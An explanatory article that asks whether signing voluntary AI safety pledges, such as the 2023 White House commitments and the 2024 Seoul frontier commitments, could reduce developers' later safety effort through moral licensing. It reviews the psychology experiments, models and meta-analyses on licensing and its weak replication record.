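# Moral Licensing and AI Safety Pledges: Does Signing Lower Later Effort?

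## What is moral licensing, and what have AI developers and governments pledged?

Moral licensing is the hypothesis in social psychology that doing a good deed can lead a person to behave less well afterwards than they would have without it. In *Moral Self-Licensing*, Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010) explain the effect by proposing that people with a good record worry less about feeling or appearing immoral. They also describe studies in which imagining a good deed, or stating a good intention, seemed to be enough to produce the effect. Psychologists call it prospective licensing when the good deed is only planned or promised.

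Since 2023 many of the largest AI developers have signed public promises about safety, most prominently at the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. These commitments are voluntary, so a signer who breaks them faces no legal penalty. If prospective licensing works on organisations as some psychologists think it works on individuals, a developer that signs could test its models less thoroughly than if it had never signed. Signing could also have the opposite effect, called moral consistency, in which a good deed or promise leads to more good behaviour. Anyone who asks companies to sign a pledge is presumably counting on something like it.

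### The hiring experiments

The standard demonstration of licensing is Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In its main hiring experiment, 132 Princeton undergraduates made two recruitment decisions in a row.

In the first task, participants chose one of five applicants for a starting position at a consulting firm. Monin and Miller made one applicant clearly the best, with an economics degree from a prestigious institution and the highest grades. Some participants saw a photograph of a white woman attached to that application, and others saw an African American man. The other four applicants were always white men, and in the comparison group the best applicant was too. Over 83% of participants picked the best applicant, and the proportion did not differ reliably between the groups.

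The second task, after a few filler questions, was about a job in a setting that seemed unwelcoming to women or to Black people. Half the participants imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to tour building sites and bargain with foremen. The other half imagined being the police chief of a historically all-white town where a Black patrolman had recently quit over hostile working conditions. Participants then rated whether the job suited one sex, or one ethnicity, better than another, on a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

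On that scale, where 4 is neutral, the comparison group averaged 4.4, a slight lean towards a man or a white person. Participants who had first had the chance to choose a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8. The difference between the two averages is the licensing effect. If the second group had averaged below 4.4, the result would have been moral consistency. The 4.8 alone would not show licensing, because people with no chance to show their lack of prejudice also leaned that way. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, therefore define both patterns relative to a control group. They also note that licensing can mean more bad behaviour or less good behaviour. For example, an AI developer could release a model it would otherwise have held back, or spend fewer hours on testing.

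The good deed in this experiment required little sacrifice. Monin and Miller point out that turning down the best candidate would have been self-defeating, so choosing her was little indication of anyone's attitude to women. They also ran a smaller experiment, with 30 students, to test whether the licence depends on an audience. Some participants received the second task from a different experimenter, who they believed would not see their first answer. They leaned towards a white officer about as much (4.8) as those who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9), while the comparison group averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that the first choice had reassured people about themselves and had not merely improved how they looked to others. With roughly ten people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it is relevant to whether a pledge could license a signer in private as well as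 in public.

Psychologists express gaps like these as effect sizes, so that they can compare studies that use different scales. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

In the main hiring experiment, the gap was 0.4 points and the published statistics imply a spread of roughly 0.9 points, which gives a d of about 0.44. If answers follow a bell curve and one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the licensed group will give the more lopsided answer about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

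Ferguson and colleagues report a much larger d for the original research, 0.87, which corresponds to about 73 times in 100. That number fits a companion experiment, not the main hiring experiment. In the companion experiment, students judged five statements about women before answering the cement-company question. One group read crude versions ("Most women are not really smart"), and another read versions with "some" in place of "most", which are harder to reject. Men who had rejected the cruder statements then favoured a man for the job more strongly than men given the "some" versions, at 5.1 against 4.4. The wording made no difference among women. *An open review of Many Labs 3*, a commentary on the project that later repeated the study, also identifies the original by this difference between the sexes. So 0.87 is probably the size of the effect among 56 male students, and the replication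 put it at only 0.15.

### The White House commitments

The first of the two AI pledges dates from July 2023, when the Biden administration published eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Signers undertook to:

- test their models by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, using both staff and outside experts, and covering biological, chemical, radiological, cyber and societal risks as well as a model's capacity to copy itself;
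- work toward sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and other companies;
- invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers and disloyal insiders;
- offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or similar mechanisms that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
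- publish reports on each significant new model, including its limitations and the safety tests it went through;
- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises demand much more of AI developers than others. Outside testing takes money and can delay a release, but the last promise on the list seems to require developers to give up little or nothing.

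*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 companies that signed the commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The second round of commitments, in September, covered more models than the first, in July, but on somewhat softer terms. Five of the eight commitments (testing, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports) apply only to models "within scope". In July that meant models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company could therefore release its best model yet without those five commitments applying, as long as the model still trailed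 GPT-4. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at the signer's own most advanced model, so each new best model from a lagging company came within scope. But it also required signers to give significant attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and it made testing and information sharing subject to privacy law and contractual obligations.

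### The Seoul commitments and frontier safety frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signers. Nine had already signed at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

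The Seoul text restates the White House practices in a single paragraph. Its main new requirement is that each company publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a framework might set as a threshold the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, then describe how the company will test for that ability and which safeguards must be working before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, notes that such policies also include conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards fall short.

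The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, commit companies to assessing risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Companies also set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them. They decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold. The commitments also cover staffing, accountability and public transparency, with an exception for sensitive commercial information. Companies may change their approach later if they announce the change and give reasons.

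Outsiders can easily check whether a company published a framework by the French summit. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to assess because it does not apply until a model reaches a threshold set by the company itself. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve published frameworks and describes many of their commitments as too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies have kept them.

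Governments have also made promises, including the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. By July 2024, 55 nations had endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). When companies made their pledge in July 2023, the White House called the commitments "only a first step" and promised to pursue legislation. Licensing could therefore affect a government when it signs a declaration itself or when it takes comfort in having obtained signatures from companies.

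### When a pledge counts as a licence

The hypothesis that signing licenses a company needs an exact statement, because it is easy to confuse with the complaint that companies break their word. Effort here means whatever a company spends on safety, whether in staff, money, testing time or delayed releases. Three quantities matter:

- E is the effort that the company makes after signing.
- E₀ is the effort that it would have made over the same period had it not signed.
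- P is the effort that it promised.

Follow-through is the extent to which a signer does what it promised, and the company keeps its pledge if E is at least as large as P. Signing has caused moral licensing if E is smaller than E₀, whatever P is. Knowing whether the company kept its pledge therefore does not tell us whether licensing occurred.

Suppose that a company promises 100 hours of outside testing for each new model. With invented figures, the four possible cases look like this:

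| | Effort lower than without the pledge | Effort higher than without the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledge kept** | Licensing: it would have done 150 hours and does 100 | Consistency: it would have done 40 hours and does 100 |
| **Pledge broken** | Licensing: it would have done 80 hours and does 50 | Consistency: it would have done 20 hours and does 60 |

A scorecard of kept and broken promises would mislead in two of these cases. It would credit one company with keeping its promise even though the pledge led it to cut testing from 150 hours to 100. It would also record a broken promise for the company that went from 20 hours to 60 because of the pledge.

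E can also equal E₀, in which case signing changed nothing. Part of the Seoul pledge may have had no effect on some signers. The UK government's announcement asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and it quotes an OpenAI executive referring to the framework OpenAI had adopted the year before. OpenAI could keep that part of the pledge with a document it already had.

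Effort also has to include work that the pledge does not mention. Monin and Miller's participants first chose the woman or the Black man, and the effect appeared in a separate decision about a different job. A developer could likewise do all the red-teaming it promised but cut back on other safety work that no commitment covers. Anyone who checked only whether it kept the pledge would miss this.

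The main difficulty is that nobody can observe E₀. Monin and Miller could estimate it because they decided who saw which applicant, which gave them a comparison group. There is no such group for AI developers. Comparing a company before and after it signed does not solve the problem, since competition, new laws or more capable models might have changed its effort anyway. Comparing signers with non-signers introduces selection bias, because the two groups may have differed before anyone signed. Selection may also explain differences in scores among signers. Wang and colleagues found that the companies that signed earliest tended to score better on their rubric, and they suggest that those companies' business practices already suited the commitments. They recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they did under each commitment, in part to show whether the pledge changed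 their behavior. The 2023 commitments did not require this.

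## How could signing a pledge lower later effort?

Psychologists and economists have proposed three main ways a good deed could lead to a later lapse. In the moral credits account, good deeds build a balance that later lapses draw down. In the moral credentials account, good deeds make a doubtful act look innocent. In the reputation account, someone whom others already think well of gains less from further good conduct. All three began as explanations of individual behavior, and extending them to a company requires further assumptions, some of which are conjecture.

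### Moral credits

Merritt and colleagues trace the credits account to the psychologist Mordecai Nisan and explain it by comparing good deeds to bank deposits. A person with a positive balance can make a withdrawal by doing something bad, knowing that the act is bad but feeling entitled to it. Ferguson and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of self-image. People have a level at which they feel comfortably moral, and a good deed that takes them above it leaves room for a lapse.

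Suppose an executive signs a safety pledge and thinks better of their own conduct as a result. A few weeks later, they have to decide whether to test a new model for another two weeks. Skipping the extra testing would normally make them uncomfortable, but it bothers them less because they feel they have already done something good by signing.

A pledge can lower effort in this way only if people give themselves credit for the promise before acting on it. Like Merritt and colleagues, Effron and Conway (2015), in *When virtue leads to villainy*, conclude that planning to do good can be enough. People may even give themselves extra credit for promises. In the four studies in *Moral self-judgment is stronger for future than past actions*, with 915 participants, people thought they deserved more credit for future good deeds than for past ones. But they also thought they deserved more blame for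 future misdeeds, so a signer might also dread breaking the pledge more.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how credits could lower effort. A developer aims at a moral standing of 100 points, and each hour of safety testing earns one point. Without a pledge it does 100 hours, so E₀ is 100. If signing supplies 30 points, 70 hours of testing are enough to reach the target. But signing may also lead the people who run the company to think of it as a careful one and to act accordingly. If L is the credit from signing and C is this consistency effect, both measured in hours, then

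E = E₀ − L + C

When L is 30, a C of 10 lowers testing from 100 hours to 80, which is licensing. A C of 30 leaves testing at 100 hours, and a C of 50 raises it to 120, which is moral consistency.

We can measure only the difference between L and C from behaviour. If signing didn't change effort, that could be because neither effect exists or because the two cancel out.

The fixed target is probably the least realistic part of this illustration. Companies also test their models because customers expect it, the law requires it, or a failure would be expensive. If reasons like these account for 90 of the 100 hours, a credit of 30 points can displace at most the other ten hours.

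Moral credits should also be limited. Merritt and colleagues point out that bad behaviour uses them up, so the credit model predicts only a limited amount of it after each good deed. A single signature could not excuse years of reduced testing unless something renewed the credit, such as further pledges or repeated praise for the first one.

Ferguson and colleagues describe another limit, added by later theorists, who expect people not to use moral credit to excuse a lapse that would make them look like hypocrites. Such a lapse is plainly wrong and in the same domain as the good deed. On this view, a developer that had promised outside testing would hesitate to skip it but might cut its research on bias.

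The pooled experiments do not fit this prediction. Ferguson and colleagues report averages in Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples, with positive values indicating licensing. The average was 0.25 across 22 results where worries about hypocrisy should have prevented licensing, and −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, across 132 results where credits should have produced it. The test was indirect, because the researchers had to treat active misdeeds as plainly wrong and failures to do good as ambiguous. They then reclassified the misdeeds by whether participants had an innocent excuse. That left only five results in the hypocrisy group, too few to support a conclusion, but the average where credits should have produced licensing was still about zero.

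### Moral credentials

On the credentials account, a good record changes what a later act seems to mean. Merritt and colleagues give the example of an employer who fires a Black employee, which could be explained by the employer's racism or the employee's incompetence. An employer with a record of opposing racism can be confident that the firing will seem to be due to incompetence.

Decisions about AI safety are often ambiguous in this way. A developer that shortens its tests may be careless, or it may have good reason to think the new model poses little risk. A signed pledge is evidence of good character, and it could persuade the developer's staff and outsiders that the innocent explanation is correct. The people who made the decision would then see no reason to feel guilty.

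Credentials could do more damage than credits because, as Merritt and colleagues note, they do not run out. They can make any number of later acts seem acceptable, as long as each has an innocent explanation. People who approve a shorter test should still regard it as a lapse if credits are at work, but should think it acceptable if credentials are. Researchers could in principle ask them, although employees might not answer candidly.

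Moral credentials would not work where the standard is clear. If a developer promises 100 hours of outside testing and does 50, its good character does not make it look as if it kept the promise. The Seoul commitments leave more room for interpretation where they ask for risk assessment during training "as appropriate". The good deed and the later act also have to be related. A safety pledge could make a short safety test look reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the company cheated its suppliers.

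The pooled evidence doesn't support this account either. Ferguson and colleagues looked at 87 results in which the two acts belonged to the same domain and the second was ambiguous by their first measure. The average g was −0.16, a small consistency effect, whereas the theory predicts licensing. With the revised classification, it was −0.06 and no longer distinguishable from zero. Merritt and colleagues suspect that credits and credentials work in different situations, and sometimes together. If so, a pooled average could hide both effects, but the theory would also be harder to test.

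### Reputation

The first two accounts can operate within one person's mind, but the reputation account depends on other people, to whom a pledge gives a reason to think well of the signer. Journalists, customers and officials may then trust the company more and ask fewer questions, so it has less to gain from extra testing. A purely calculating management could therefore decide against that testing even if nobody at the company felt virtuous.

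Some evidence supports a reputational effect. Susewind and Walkowitz (2020), in *Symbolic Moral Self-Completion*, report that social recognition for prosocial behaviour reduces later moral striving, and a meta-analysis by Rotella, Jung and Chinn found strong support for licensing only when other people were watching. But in a small experiment by Monin and Miller, changing the audience made almost no difference. Merritt and colleagues suggest that people who act in private may still imagine how others would react if they knew, which would partly reconcile these findings.

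Whether a good reputation protects a signer from blame depends on the lapse and on who judges it. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment by Effron and Monin in which participants read about a corporate executive who, for example, promoted five white employees and passed over two Black ones. Participants condemned the executive less if they had learned of an admirable record. The record did not help when the transgression was blatant and in the same domain as the good deeds, such as passing over Black employees on openly racist grounds after fighting to recruit more minority staff, because the executive then seemed hypocritical.

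People at risk of harm also seem less forgiving. In another experiment that Merritt and colleagues review, a white speaker made a potentially offensive claim about African Americans, sometimes after first denying that he was racist. The denial made him seem marginally less racist to white participants and significantly more racist to Black participants. If pledges work the same way, signing one might reassure an AI company's investors but make people who expect its products to harm them more suspicious.

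### A model of public and private conduct

Hong, Tirole and Zhang (2025), in *Moral Licensing*, turn the reputation account into a mathematical model. People in the model differ in how much they want to do good, and observers cannot see this motivation directly. Everybody agrees on which act is good, and it costs everyone the same. People also care what others infer about them. With a single choice to make, a person's payoff is

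payoff = (v − c) × a + μ × v̂

Here a is 1 if the person does the good act and 0 otherwise, v is the person's motivation and c is the cost of the act. The term v̂ is the observers' estimate of v once they have seen the choice, and μ is the weight that the person gives to that estimate. People whose motivation exceeds a cutoff, v*, do the good act. The cutoff satisfies

v* = c − μ × Δ

where Δ is the gap in average motivation between people above the cutoff and people below it. A bigger μ lowers the cutoff, so a concern for appearances makes more people behave well.

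Hong and colleagues then divide a person's dealings into a public part, which everyone sees, and a private part, which only the people directly involved see. Those people see the public conduct too. The public share of dealings is t and the private share is s = 1 − t. In equilibrium, some people do good in both parts, some only in public and some in neither. If A_both, A_public and A_neither are the average motivations of these groups, the private cutoff is

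v_private = c − μ × (A_both − A_public)

The licensing effect comes from the term A_public. If all conduct were private, observers would group a person who behaved badly with the least motivated people. Someone who has done good in public has already shown they are not in that group, so bad private conduct harms their image less. This reduces the reward for good private conduct, so the cutoff rises.

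The public cutoff includes an extra reward:

v_public = c − μ × [Δ + (s/t) × (A_public − A_neither)]

Here Δ is the motivation gap at the public cutoff. The second term in the brackets is there because a public good deed also impresses the people who will see private conduct. When the public part is small, a few good deeds impress a large private audience. Hong and colleagues call this cheap signalling.

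A numerical illustration helps to show the size and direction of these effects. Let motivation be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and set c at 0.6 and μ at 0.4, both invented values. If everything is private, or everything is public, the cutoff is 0.4 and 60% of people do good. Solving the equations for mixtures of the two gives:

| Public share of dealings | People doing good in public | People doing good in private | Average over all dealings |
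|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 59% | 66% |
| 50% | 69% | 54% | 62% |
| 80% | 62% | 52% | 60% |

In every row, private conduct is below the 60% benchmark and public conduct is above it. Both get worse as the public part grows. The average stays at or above 60% here because the extra good conduct in public makes up for the loss in private.

An AI developer's signed pledge or published safety framework would be public, but only staff and perhaps a few contractors or officials would know how thorough the company's internal tests were. The model predicts that these insiders would see less careful testing than if the company had no public record to rely on.

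That prediction fails if everyone signs. Observers learn nothing about anyone's motivation from a public act that everybody performs, so in the model it gives no licence. A pledge that nearly every leading developer has signed should therefore have little licensing effect through reputation, though it could still reassure the signers about themselves.

Hong and colleagues also consider observers who dislike hypocrisy and impose an additional penalty on the image of people who behave well only in public. With this penalty, fewer people do good in public and more do good in private. In the illustration with equal public and private shares, a penalty of 0.1 narrows the gap between the rates of doing good in public and in private from 15 percentage points to 8.

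In the basic model, people make all their choices at once, whereas a company signs first and decides about testing later. A second version covers acts in sequence, where people do not know about the second choice when they make the first. The audience can be the person's own conscience. Signalling through easy acts then disappears, but licensing can still occur as long as the second act is not much easier than the first. Signing a pledge is usually easier than carrying it out, so pledges would normally meet this condition. The fit is imperfect, however, because a company that signs knows what it will have to do next.

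To test the basic model, Hong and colleagues ran an experiment with 179 students at Wuhan University in October 2022. Students could give up 20 yuan, about $2.70, to provide a lunch worth 30 yuan for a low-paid street cleaner. There were five possible recipients and five observers. Each student made decisions for six situations, which ranged from entirely private to entirely public. In the mixed situations, all five observers saw the public decision, but only some also saw the private one. The observers rated the student's generosity, and higher ratings earned the student more money.

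About 59% of students gave when all decisions were private and 57% when all were public. Private giving fell when only some decisions were public. With one public recipient, the odds of a private gift were 0.55 times the odds of a gift in the all-private situation, and with four they were 0.21 times those odds. With one public recipient, the odds of a public gift were 3.3 times the all-private odds, but with four the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Roughly three-quarters of the students made choices that fitted the theory exactly.

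The model implies that total giving should rise at first as the public part grows. Totals roughly followed this pattern among students who earned less from good ratings, but among those who earned more, giving was lowest in the middle of the range. Hong and colleagues suggest that steps of one recipient may have been too coarse to reveal the initial rise.

The experiment is good evidence that people trade private generosity for public generosity when ratings affect their pay, but weaker evidence about pledges. The students decided on all six situations together, so nobody did a good deed and then made less effort afterwards. They also gave actual money rather than just promising to.

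### What might tip the balance towards consistency?

Much research on behaviour predicts the opposite of licensing. According to self-perception theory, which Ferguson and colleagues describe, people infer their character from their past actions and then try to act consistently with it. An executive who signs a safety pledge might conclude that they care about safety and fund more safety work. In the earlier illustration, this would increase C. Individual studies suggest several conditions that could determine which effect is larger.

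People may do less after a moral act if they see it as progress, which lets them turn to something else, than if they see it as a sign of commitment, which leaves them with more to do. In two experiments reported in *A matter of perspective* (Susewind and Hoelzl, 2014), people considered their past moral behaviour either as progress towards a goal or as a sign of commitment to it. Those who focused on progress showed less moral striving afterwards than people who considered nonmoral behaviour, while those who focused on commitment tended to show more.

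Existing commitment may have a similar effect. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which Democrats expressed support for either Barack Obama or John Kerry, then divided money between an organisation serving a white community and one serving a Black community. Supporting Obama led participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice to give more to the white organisation. It led those who scored lower to give slightly more to the Black organisation, although that result was marginal. By analogy, a pledge might do the most harm at companies that already cared least about safety.

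An AI pledge can be seen as either progress or commitment. Under the Seoul text, each company had to publish a framework by a certain date, and a company that met the deadline could regard the matter as finished. Companies also agreed to assess risks for as long as they develop frontier models, which sounds more like a continuing commitment. No experiment has tested which view is more common among the people who run these companies.

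Whether signing lowers later effort may also depend on how much sacrifice the pledge requires. Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) argue in *Paying to Be Nice* that people who make a sacrifice to do good come to see themselves as the kind of person who does good, so they keep doing it. A good deed that requires no sacrifice does little to change how they see themselves, and licensing may follow. They report support from a laboratory experiment and a large field experiment. This would make pledges that require no sacrifice the most likely to lower later effort.

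In Hong and colleagues' model, a costlier public act is rarer, so it does more for a person's image and gives more cover for bad private conduct. In the illustration with equal shares, raising only the cost of the public act from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the proportion of people who behave well in private from 54% to 52%. Gneezy and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they consider what people learn about themselves, while the model concerns what others infer.

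Comparing people who sign easy pledges with people who sign demanding ones would not show which kind of pledge licenses more, because different people would choose to sign each. In the same illustration, 78% of people who do good in public also do so in private when the public act's cost parameter is 0.6, and 87% do when it is 0.7. The more demanding act attracts more motivated people, so those who perform it behave better on average even though it licenses more.

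In *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, Conway and Peetz (2012) propose that how people remember a deed affects whether they later compensate for it or act consistently with it. In three studies, people who thought concretely about what they had done, or about something recent, tended to compensate. They were less generous after recalling good deeds than after recalling bad ones. People who thought abstractly or about the distant past were more likely to act consistently. The difference in generosity may partly reflect people making amends for bad deeds, so it may overstate how much recalling good deeds reduces generosity. If Conway and Peetz are right, a company that remembers "we signed in May" is at greater risk of reducing its effort than one that remembers "we are a company that tests its models".

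Effron and Conway tried to unite these conditions under one principle. As Ferguson and colleagues summarise it, licensing should follow when people focus on the behaviour itself, and consistency when the behaviour reminds them that morality is part of who they are. The pooled results offer little support for this. The average g was 0.04 when the first task focused on behaviour and −0.06 when it focused on identity. Neither average differed reliably from zero or from the other.

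The effect did seem to depend on whether people actually performed the first act. Hypothetical first acts, which Ferguson and colleagues took to include agreeing to do something in future, led to licensing on average (0.17), while acts that people performed led to consistency (−0.16). That would be worrying for pledges, but the difference was no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for other differences between the studies, such as whether the second act was good or bad.

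### From a person to a company

Companies don't feel guilt or self-regard, so an explanation that depends on those feelings has to work through the people in the company. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* (Bouzzine and Lueg, 2022), which is about corporate social responsibility (CSR), describes one way this could happen. A leader takes moral credit for good conduct, whether their own or the company's, and later uses it to excuse misconduct. Employees see this and may be pressured to take part. Outsiders who think well of the company are slow to believe that anything is wrong, so the misconduct becomes routine. If it is exposed, the company announces stronger policies, which restore its reputation and give its leaders new moral credit.

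Controls within the company could interrupt this process. Bouzzine and Lueg suggest reminding leaders of the risk, vetting candidates for leadership and setting precise rules on how leaders may spend budgets. They expect the misconduct to become more entrenched if leaders visibly override such controls.

Their framework is mostly theoretical. They found only two empirical studies that tested the connection directly, along with anecdotes such as Volkswagen, which won praise for its environmental reporting before it was found to have cheated in emissions tests. That case shows that a company can get good publicity while cheating, but not that Volkswagen would have cheated less without the publicity.

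The person who signs an AI pledge may not be the person who decides how much testing to do. If a chief executive signs and a research director sets the testing schedule, licensing can occur only if the director takes some of the credit for the pledge. Experiments on vicarious licensing suggest this is possible. In Kouchaki's 2011 experiments, people gave more prejudiced answers about job applicants after learning that members of their own group had behaved without prejudice. The effect depended on how strongly they identified with the group. Employees who identify with their company might likewise take credit for its pledge, but the experiments did not involve corporate pledges.

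*Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?* examines a setting closer to the workplace. In one of its three studies, researchers recruited 240 people who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some read about Amazon's environmental and charitable work, and others read about its commercial success. The researchers also varied whether participants read that their tasks helped scientists or that the work was useful to themselves. At the end, participants said how much of a possible $50 bonus they would give to charity.

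When participants had read that their work helped others, the account of Amazon's good deeds raised the average donation from $11.26 to $16.29. When they had read that their work benefited themselves, it lowered the average from $13.83 to $11.40, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides better evidence of consistency than of licensing. Many people who work on AI safety presumably regard their work as meaningful, so they would be more likely to show consistency. However, the result may not carry over from casual online workers to salaried engineers.

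A pledge could also lower effort by giving managers a reason to refuse requests for safety work. Suppose a safety team has been asking for more staff, and managers have had to answer its case on the merits. After signing, managers can reply that the company has already dealt with safety, and the request fails even though the pledge never mentioned staffing. This is conjecture. It would make E smaller than E₀, but it may not count as moral licensing, since nobody has to feel or appear more moral for it to happen.

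A pledge could just as well strengthen the case for safety work. A safety team that previously had only its own judgement to rely on could point to a public promise signed by the chief executive, which managers might find harder to refuse. The effect probably depends on who already wins such disputes and on whether the pledge contains anything specific enough to quote.

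## Does moral licensing replicate?

The moral licensing effect is probably much smaller than psychologists first thought. Early reviews estimated an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. When other researchers repeated some of the best-known experiments with larger samples, most found no licensing, and some found moral consistency instead. The average now looks closer to 0.1 than to 0.3, and it could be zero. One recent meta-analysis suggests that licensing is real but occurs only when other people are watching, though no large study has tested this directly. *Moral Accounting and Real Effort* (Feess, Sarel and Schilling, March 2026) still described the evidence as mixed.

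### The first two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average that gives more weight to the more precise ones. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the licensed group will behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 59 times in 100. Effects varied a good deal between studies, and the only characteristic that helped explain the variation was whether a study had been published, with published studies showing larger effects.

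The studies were also small, averaging about 81 participants. Blanken and colleagues concluded that researchers would need much larger samples to draw any firm conclusions about licensing.

Suppose that a researcher puts n people in a licensed group and n in a control group. The standard error of d, which measures how far chance typically pushes a study's result from the true value, is about √(2/n). By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, because a result falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

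n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The table applies this to Blanken and colleagues' average and to two later estimates. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, found 0.15, and Ferguson and colleagues found an average of 0.11 across a wider set of experiments. The last column assumes the median sample in their collection, 84 people, split into two equal groups.

| True effect | People needed per group | People needed in total | Chance that a study of 84 people detects it |
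|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 164 | 328 | 29% |
| 0.15 | 698 | 1,396 | 10% |
| 0.11 | 1,298 | 2,596 | 7% |

So a typical study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting licensing, even if the most optimistic of these estimates was right. Such studies should produce mostly null results, but the published results are not mostly null.

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, reached almost the same average, 0.32, from 106 results. They left out prospective licensing, which Blanken and colleagues had included. Their average was 0.49 for published results and 0.09 for unpublished ones.

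They also proposed that culture matters. The average effect was 0.51 in North America, 0.24 in Western Europe and −0.37 in South-East Asia, where the negative figure indicates moral consistency. The Asian figure is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because all five results behind it came from the same 111 people in Thailand.

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch used a seriously flawed calculation to check whether missing studies could have produced their average. They concluded that it would take 4,531 unpublished null results to make the average statistically insignificant.

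### Correcting for publication bias

Publication bias, the distortion that arises when positive results are published more often than null ones, is worst when studies are small. With 42 people in each group, a result is significant only if the observed d is at least 0.43. If the true effect is 0.15, about one such study in ten will reach that threshold by chance, and each will overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9 or more. If a journal publishes mainly those studies, the average effect it reports will be badly inflated, even if every researcher was honest.

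Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, compared the data behind the two meta-analyses and found several errors. The most striking concerned an experiment by Mazar and Zhong on environmentally friendly shopping. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered it twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5, when the correct figure was about 0.5. Mazar and Zhong had mislabelled their standard errors as standard deviations, and dividing by these much smaller numbers inflated the effect. Kuper and Bott also removed studies that did not measure licensing in the usual sense and combined results from the same participants. This left 76 independent results, with an average effect of 0.27.

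They then explained that the figure of 4,531 is flawed because it assumes the missing studies average zero. If the true effect is zero and researchers publish mainly positive results, the unpublished results will be negative on average, so far fewer of them would be enough.

Kuper and Bott used two better methods, which rest on different assumptions. One, known as PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that publication bias inflates small studies more than large ones. It fits a straight line through the results:

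observed effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

If there is no bias, small and large studies should find the same effect on average, so the slope b₁ should be about zero. A positive slope suggests that small studies with unimpressive results are missing. The intercept b₀ is the predicted effect for a perfectly precise study, one with a standard error of zero, and serves as the corrected estimate. If b₀ differs reliably from zero, the researcher refits the line using the square of the standard error instead, because the resulting estimate is less biased when there is a real effect.

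For the licensing studies, the slope was 1.36 and the intercept −0.05. A study of 84 people has a standard error of about 0.22, so its predicted effect is 0.25. For a study of 600 people, the predicted effect is only 0.06. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.26 to 0.16.

The other method, a three-parameter selection model, assumes that true effects vary around an average and that nonsignificant results have a different chance of publication from significant ones. It estimates the average effect, the spread of true effects, and the relative chance that a nonsignificant result gets published by finding the values that make the observed results most likely. If nonsignificant results were half as likely to be published as significant ones, each one in the collection would in effect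 count as two. This method gave a corrected d of 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. Its evidence of bias fell just short of significance.

It isn't obvious which estimate to prefer. PET-PEESE can overcorrect when a real effect exists. It would also mislead if researchers had correctly predicted their effect sizes and recruited fewer participants when they expected larger effects, but Kuper and Bott think this is unlikely because nobody in the field knew what made the effect larger or smaller.

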